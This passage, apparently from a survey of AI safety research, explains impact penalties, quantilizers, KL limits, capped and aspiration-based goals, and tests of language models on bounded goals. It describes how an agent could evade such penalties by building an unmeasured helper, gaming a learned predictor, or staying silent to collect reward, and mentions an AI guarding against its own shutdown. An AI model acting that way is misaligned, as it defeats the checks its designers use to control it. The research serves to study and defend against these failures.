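But a stepwise baseline soon treats the effects of the agent's own past actions as normal. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. If the penalty includes forecast effects, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues returned in 2020 to comparing outcomes with a world where the agent never acted. They suggest preventing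 offsetting through the task reward, for example by rewarding the robot for every moment the vase is intact instead of for rescuing it. That works if the designers know which effects are part of the task.

Every version except the first also needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing". In the 2018 paper's example, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an AI driver would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. If a town's water supply would fail within a day without its AI manager, almost any plan that kept some water running might escape a penalty on losses.

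### A larger world

All these tests used tiny grids. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test and warned that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. The test separately records how much the agent disturbs fragile green patterns, which do not affect its reward.

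Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method there with a single extra goal. A neural network learned to compress images of the game into one number, which served as the goal. In the most chaotic of four tasks, the agent earned 111 per cent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 per cent of its side effects. In the three calmer tasks, it caused about 28, 63 and 75 per cent of the ordinary agent's side effects, and in one of them it earned less reward. A cruder penalty for every changed cell prevented more damage in two of the calm tasks, but in the chaotic one the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

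It is impressive that such an uninformative goal protected anything, but the researchers could not explain why four or eight extra goals worked worse than one, even though more goals had helped in small grids. The agent also stopped moving when the weight on the penalty was too high. The hovering co-pilot failed in a similar way, but its failure was less safe because it overrode a player who was trying to land, whereas the SafeLife agent only became useless.

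### A helper that the penalty does not measure

The SafeLife agent could build only patterns of cells. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed how a more capable agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent.

Suppose the only extra goal is to reach a red button eight steps away. With a discount rate of 0.9, the agent's ability to achieve it is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The designers expect the penalty to stop the agent from acquiring great power, such as the ability to teleport, because teleporting would raise this number by getting the agent to the button sooner. The agent then builds a helper with instructions never to bring the agent closer to the button or keep it further away, and otherwise to pursue the agent's real task by any means. The helper learns to teleport, but the agent's own ability to reach the button is still 0.43, so its penalty is zero.

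With the stepwise baseline, the agent can then do nothing forever, and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does, because it compares doing nothing with doing nothing. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted works better, because the helper has to keep the agent's abilities at their original level. According to Armstrong's analysis, that baseline still gives real protection against lost abilities, so relative reachability mostly still works. Protection against gained abilities mostly fails, and preventing an AI from gaining power was a large part of the case for attainable utility.

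Turner responded by dropping the extra goals and measuring only the agent's ability to achieve its own task. An agent cannot hide a gain in that ability from the measure without giving up the gain itself. But Armstrong found that the agent could still avoid the penalty by programming its helper to hold it back for one turn if it finishes the helper on time. Finishing and pausing then look equally good, so building the helper adds no measurable gain. Turner largely accepted the point. He had no fix, but he noted that earlier objections to the method had turned out to be fixable and expected the same of this one. His revised penalty also no longer serves its original purpose, because breaking a vase doesn't change a robot's ability to walk across a room.

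It is hard to design a helper that leaves many different abilities exactly as they were. This difficulty protects against a weak optimiser, which couldn't design such a helper, but not against a strong one.

### Overseers in place of extra goals

By October 2024, Turner found the worry about vases quaint, because a robot controlled by a language model would know that its owner wanted the vase whole. The robot would more likely break it by misjudging its own movements. He still hoped the method might one day make AI agents check with people before doing anything drastic.

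Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the form of the penalty to language-model agents. A strong model proposes several actions and gives each a score U. Weaker overseers, such as smaller models, then score the same actions, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

U − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default, such as referring the decision to someone else. After each action the system adjusts the weight λ by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 good outcomes cancel one bad one.

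This replaces guesswork about the weight with a rule. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced unethical actions while preserving the agent's score. The observed rates closely matched the targets in both experiments.

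The system can learn from bad outcomes only after it finds out about them, and a good long-run average helps little if the first bad outcome is irreversible. An action also gets no penalty, whatever the penalty's weight, if every overseer scores it the same as the default. The overseers can judge anything, from safety to coding conventions, so the method no longer depends on optionality. The method shows that this form of penalty can work with language models, but it doesn't show whether a penalty based on the number of open possibilities would work too.

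### What a limit protects

A limit has a natural stopping point, because a penalty cannot fall below zero. It would also be better for Ana, who wanted to turn a quarry into a lake. Suppose she has £1 million and decides to buy the quarry, and her AI is penalised for reducing what she can afford. She would have bought the quarry if the AI had done nothing, so the AI is not penalised for her purchase and would gain nothing by talking her out of it.

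That example assumes that the penalty counts Ana's options. The measures that researchers have tested count the agent's own options, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that this differs from measuring human power. A robot can easily reduce a person's options while keeping its own. If it locks someone in a room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so the simplest version of relative reachability doesn't penalise it.

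Counting people's options would also make Armstrong's loophole harder to use, at least when the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted. If a helper destroyed someone's options, the penalty would rise just as if the AI had done it itself. But the AI would then need a model of what each person can do, and the designers would have to decide how much each person's losses count.

A limit can remove an optimiser's incentive to add useless options. Relative reachability penalises each lost state and gives no credit for new ones, so an AI could not make up for closing off three careers by adding a keypad. A penalty for reducing total empowerment would allow that trade. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and destroys the vase, which could leave empowerment unchanged.

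Useless options that already exist can still distort the penalty. A person with four possible careers and a working keypad that can show 1,024 patterns has 4,096 possible combinations of career and pattern. Closing three careers puts 75 per cent of them out of reach, while breaking the keypad puts 99.9 per cent out of reach. Under this penalty, an AI that had to do one or the other would close the careers. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback, which would correct this if the feedback covered the states the AI was about to close off.

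## Can an AI be designed not to push its objective to the extreme?

A strong optimiser can search for gaps in a penalty on lost possibilities, as it can in any other formula. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit the optimiser's search, whatever the objective. Others change the objective so that very high scores are worth little or nothing extra.

### Picking at random from good ordinary actions

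Suppose an AI plans improvements for a town and scores each plan by the options it gives residents. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest score, which might close off three careers and install a keypad whose many codes count as options. A quantilizer starts from the plans human planners might draw up, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the best fraction, such as the top 1 per cent. Jessica Taylor proposed this design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which described her results in *New paper* (2015).

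The design limits hidden costs, meaning harms that the score leaves out. In a top-1-per-cent quantilizer, each plan in the top group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other plan becomes impossible. No harm can become more than 100 times as likely, so for a fraction q,

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of an ordinary plan

Suppose one ordinary plan in ten million swaps careers for keypads and does 1,000 units of hidden harm. An ordinary planner then causes 0.0001 units of harm on average. The keypad plans all score in the top 1 per cent, so the quantilizer has a one in 100,000 chance of picking one and causes 0.01 units on average. A maximiser is certain to pick one and causes 1,000. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

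This AI mostly avoids keypads because human planners don't build them. The information about what people value comes from their behaviour instead of the formula, so nobody had to specify that careers matter more than patterns on a screen.

The bound gives no protection when the harm is already common. Suppose one water company in 50 confuses its customers with hundreds of nearly identical tariffs. If plans like that score highest on a count of options, they will fill the entire top 1 per cent. Similarly, if one financial adviser in 50 talks clients out of large purchases, a quantilizer scored on Ana's options could talk her out of them every time.

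Repetition weakens the bound too. A quantilizer that made a million separate choices, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a keypad plan, would pick about ten of them. A sequence of choices weakens the bound further, because each step can depend on the last. If an AI takes 100 steps and picks each from the top 1 per cent, some sequences become up to 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely as for a human. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, a LessWrong discussion, makes this point and adds that a task like curing cancer requires the AI to do something unlikely. If a human researcher had a one in a trillion chance of writing down a cure, a quantilizer choosing once from the top 1 per cent would have at most a one in ten billion chance.

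Designers could restore the bound by applying the 1 per cent rule once, to whole sequences of decisions. The AI would then do about as well as a human planner does in the best 1 per cent of attempts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to such sequences and shows that the calculation is not much harder than ordinary optimisation. The harder problem is finding a set of ordinary behaviour that is safe enough to amplify and still contains something useful.

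### The right amount of pressure

Developers of language models already use a softer limit. They train a model to score well but penalise it for departing from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) log₂(π(a)/π₀(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained model takes action a, and π₀(a) is the probability that the base policy takes it. If an AI always took an action that the base policy takes one time in a million, its divergence would be about 20 bits. A top-1-per-cent quantilizer has a divergence of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

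Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, whose theorem showed how much information a safe proxy needs, also prove a more hopeful result that they call Goldilocks' Law. The AI in their model maximises λ times its proxy score, minus its divergence from policies chosen in ignorance, where λ represents optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can convey about what they want, some proxy and some λ above zero leave the world better than it was before the AI acted. The proof requires only that some of the ignorant policies are really better than others.

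Suppose, for example, that the base policy is equally likely to pick any of a million plans. Half of them have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1. All but one of the others have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. The remaining plan is a disaster, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 10. The penalised AI picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, the average true value is 0.5. At λ = 1, it rises to 0.53, because the AI favours the better half and hardly ever picks the disaster. At λ = 2, it falls to −0.99, because the AI picks the disaster 99 per cent of the time.

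The theorem proves that a good setting exists but doesn't help anyone find it. To find it in the example, the designers would have to know about the disaster and its score, in which case they could remove the disaster. Tests at λ = 1 would look encouraging. In experiments with language models, researchers could locate the peak because they had a second, better judge to compare with, but designers of an AI scored on people's unused options would have no such judge.

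Maier and colleagues therefore want developers to set a limit on principle, by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's size. Either would reduce the risk, but nobody can tell whether the margin is wide enough without an estimate of the breaking point.

### Rare actions with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a very strict KL limit can fail to help when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still too common for the limit to work.

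Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a plan scoring above x is 1/x³. A score above 1,000 then comes up once in a billion plans. If an AI picks such plans one time in 100 and otherwise follows the base policy, its average score rises by about 15, and its divergence from the base policy is about 0.2 bits. If it instead picks plans scoring above a million, which normally come up once in 10¹⁸ plans, one time in 100,000, its average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0004 bits. By aiming higher still, an AI can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence. If the high scores are due entirely to scoring error, the people it serves gain nothing from them.

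The AI might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the score and the divergence. They also prove that when errors have light tails and are independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. They tested two open reward models, mainly on tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and the scores looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring text they found by deliberate search was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

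That is reassuring about those two models but less so about empowerment, because the echo command suggests that empowerment's errors have heavier tails. An AI under a KL penalty could leave nearly everyone's life alone and surround a few people with echoes.

### What a person would never do

The effect of a KL limit also depends on what the AI must stay close to. Designers would like to keep it close to a trusted person, but they usually have only a model trained to predict people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model can be a very different limit from staying close to the person.

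A careful predictor does not rule things out without evidence. Suppose a planner would never lie to the mayor, but a model of her puts the chance that she lies at one in 1,000, because its data on her include no situation quite like this one. An AI that lies at that rate matches the model perfectly, although its divergence from the planner herself is infinite.

A stronger optimiser can do more with this uncertainty. One hypothesis about the planner is that she behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. No data so far contradict it. If it takes 30 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that she always behaves normally, an ideal predictor still gives it about a billionth as much weight. The AI can wait for the event and then maximise reward, for a total penalty of roughly 30 bits however long it continues. More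 training data help very little, because there are always new events that are simple to describe. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run, but Cohen and colleagues found part of the same pattern in a real model.

Researchers trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at about 14 or 29 bits. With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, so the teacher could reliably score by staying silent. The first few silences used most of the budget, but further silence was then easy to predict and used almost none of it. A judge model preferred the original teacher to the silent one 89 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher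 was silent at least as often.

The smaller budget would let an AI always do something that the base model would do only one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations involves a teacher staying silent while a student tries to talk.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put the chance of a lie at 5 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks for help. If one of the models is right, an AI that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. An AI limited this way also couldn't do anything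 that a person would never do, however good the idea. The limit would not prevent the heavy-tailed failure either, since even a trusted person occasionally does something with an absurdly high score.

### Penalising where the AI ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the base policy but changes the penalty to compare the situations that the AI and the base policy reach, as well as their actions. Small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, an AI that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions while the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

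They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when an AI favours something rare:

χ² = average, over what the AI does, of (AI's frequency ÷ base frequency − 1)

In the heavy-tailed example, aiming for rarer plans reduced the AI's KL divergence from 0.2 to 0.0004 bits but raised its χ² divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a minimum for the gain in true reward. With both gains in standard deviations of ordinary behaviour, and r the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy,

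true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the minimum is −0.25, so the AI may have made things worse. The formula requires finite standard deviations, so it gives no guarantee for the most extreme heavy tails.

In the diabetes simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (all figures are in thousands). Training only on the proxy, which prioritised saving money on insulin, lowered the true reward to −599. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and the new penalty gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an AI trained on the true reward. In a traffic simulator, the AI trained on the proxy raised average speed by blocking the slip roads onto a motorway, and the new penalty prevented the collapse in true reward. The new penalty did better than the usual one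 in all five settings, though only slightly with a language model. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which real designers could not do.

If an AI were scored on people's options, this penalty would be very large for a town full of keypads, because ordinary planning almost never produces one. It would be just as large for an equally unusual town that people would love. The designers would also need to estimate r, the correlation between measured options and what people want, from the lives people lead now.

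### Goals that stop paying

Another approach is to cap the reward, so that scores above a limit add nothing. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward would prevent the failure they describe. If designers capped each person's measured options at 5 bits, an echo measured at 470 bits would count for no more than a choice between 32 careers. The cap must apply to each outcome, because an AI could still reach a cap on the average through rare, enormous scores. Caps are a drawback when extreme values are real, since a share-trading AI with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a bad day and bankruptcy.

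A cap limits how far an AI pursues its objective, but not how it does so. The keypad supplies 10 bits, so it is enough by itself to reach a 5-bit cap, and it takes fewer resources than offering 32 careers, which would also reach the cap. Satisficing has the same weakness, because a satisficer accepts any plan that reaches its target, including the keypad.

Designers could also set a target range, much as the body keeps its temperature within one. Such goals are called homeostatic, and they penalise too much as well as too little. A range of five to 20 tariffs would give an AI no reason to offer 400, but the AI could still meet the goal with five tariffs that differ by a penny.

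Diminishing returns are useful when people have several needs. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of effort between people's options and their rest, and each unit produces 1.1 of options or 1 of rest. If the AI maximises the plain sum, it puts all its effort into options and none into rest. If it maximises the sum of the square roots, it puts about 52 units into options and 48 into rest, for a total of 14.5. Putting everything into options would score only 10.5. With the square roots, a small error in the relative weights shifts the balance by about two units instead of 50.

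This protects only the needs on the list. If the designers forgot friendship, the AI would still sacrifice it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Adding caps to the diminishing returns helps more. If options and rest each stopped counting at 30 units, the AI would have no reason to use the other 40.

### The last fraction of a per cent

A bounded goal can still lead to extreme behaviour. Suppose an AI scores 1 if every resident has at least four career options in ten years, and 0 otherwise. To maximise its expected score, it must maximise the probability of success. Even if that probability is already 99 per cent, the AI still has a reason to guard against floods, hostile voters and its own shutdown.

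A small penalty for each safeguard can stop an AI from adding them endlessly. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and each safeguard cuts it to a tenth, the first three safeguards raise the chance of success by 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. An AI that lost 0.001 for each safeguard would stop after two. But this relies on the penalty reflecting the harm, and taking over the power station might count as one safeguard, with a penalty of only 0.001.

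Jobst Heitzig, who also helped design the measure of human power with its soft choice of actions, has worked with colleagues on aspiration-based agents. Designers give these agents a range for the expected result instead of a quantity to maximise, and keep any required probability of success well below 100 per cent. For example, an AI might have to succeed with a probability between 90 and 95 per cent. If one plan would succeed 99 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, it could choose between them by tossing a coin, which would give it a 92 per cent chance of success. Taking over the power station would put its probability of success outside the range.

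A target range removes the AI's reason to go to extremes, but harmful plans can still fall inside the range, so the AI needs some further way to choose. A range can also make an AI fail on purpose. For example, an AI managing a water supply might turn down a 99 per cent chance of clean water because that is above its range. Heitzig treats giving up maximisation as necessary for safety but not sufficient. Critics reply that the real danger is a capable agent with the wrong goal, whether or not it maximises. That seems too dismissive, because an AI that pursues only a limited amount of the wrong thing may leave people enough to live on.

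### Do language models keep to bounded goals?

All of this assumes that an AI will pursue the kind of goal its designers chose. Many people expect language models to be safer than classic optimisers because they predict text. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this expectation by giving models simple tasks that continue over many steps. Some tasks required a model to keep one or more quantities near a target, and others required it to balance several goals with no upper limit.

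*Notable utility monster like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the models often failed by ignoring their targets and maximising without limit. The paper stresses that the models had not simply lost track of the task. Pihlakas describes models with several goals starting to behave like a paper-clip maximiser. He considers this worse than becoming incoherent, because random errors would not all push the same way.

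Results from a shared-fishery test are more mixed. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of identical models fished from one stock for 12 simulated months and passed if any fish survived. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed, while GPT-4o-mini and every Llama and Qwen model failed. The failing groups typically collapsed the stock by taking more than 70 per cent of the fish at the first harvest. Several of the failing models lasted longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much. This suggests that some overuse comes from poor foresight, which better models may not have.

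The models in these fishery tests are far behind those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often current systems would fail. The tests also measured whether models followed stated goals, not how training on those goals would affect them. Still, they show that describing a bounded goal to a model does not guarantee bounded behaviour, so a model asked to give people "enough" options might keep adding more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose revised their paper in February 2026, and the follow-up, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, is a plan for finding out when and why models collapse into pursuing one goal.

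### Usefulness, competition and stability

Every limit on search rules out some good plans. If the value of ordinary plans follows a bell curve and the score is accurate, a top-1-per-cent quantilizer gets a plan about 2.7 standard deviations above average, while the best of a million plans would be about 4.9 above. The difference matters little for a town's bus routes but a lot for a disease that no ordinary plan would cure. Cohen and colleagues describe their proposal as a way to get decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, not the best performance possible.

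Competition would make the lost performance harder to accept. A company that moved from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent would gain about 0.7 standard deviations while raising the limit on hidden harm tenfold. The company would benefit through higher sales, while other people would bear most of the hidden harm, so its rivals would have a reason to follow. If the goal were optionality, customers might even prefer the less restrained product, because it would offer them more of whatever was counted as an option.

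A restrained AI might also build an unrestrained one. A satisficer, for example, could easily reach its target by starting a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if it would be bizarre for an ordinary person to do. That argument was more convincing in 2015, before people routinely handed tasks to AI agents. If one planner in 1,000 would give the whole job to a powerful optimiser, and that plan scored highest, a quantilizer choosing at random from the top 1 per cent of plans would do the same one time in ten.

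People can undo a quantilizer's restraint simply by choosing among its plans. Suppose a city asks a top-1-per-cent quantilizer for 1,000 plans and adopts the one with the highest score. A bad plan can then be up to 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as it would be by a human planner, even though the AI followed its rule every time. The same happens if 1,000 cities each adopt one plan and then all copy whichever city reports the most options.
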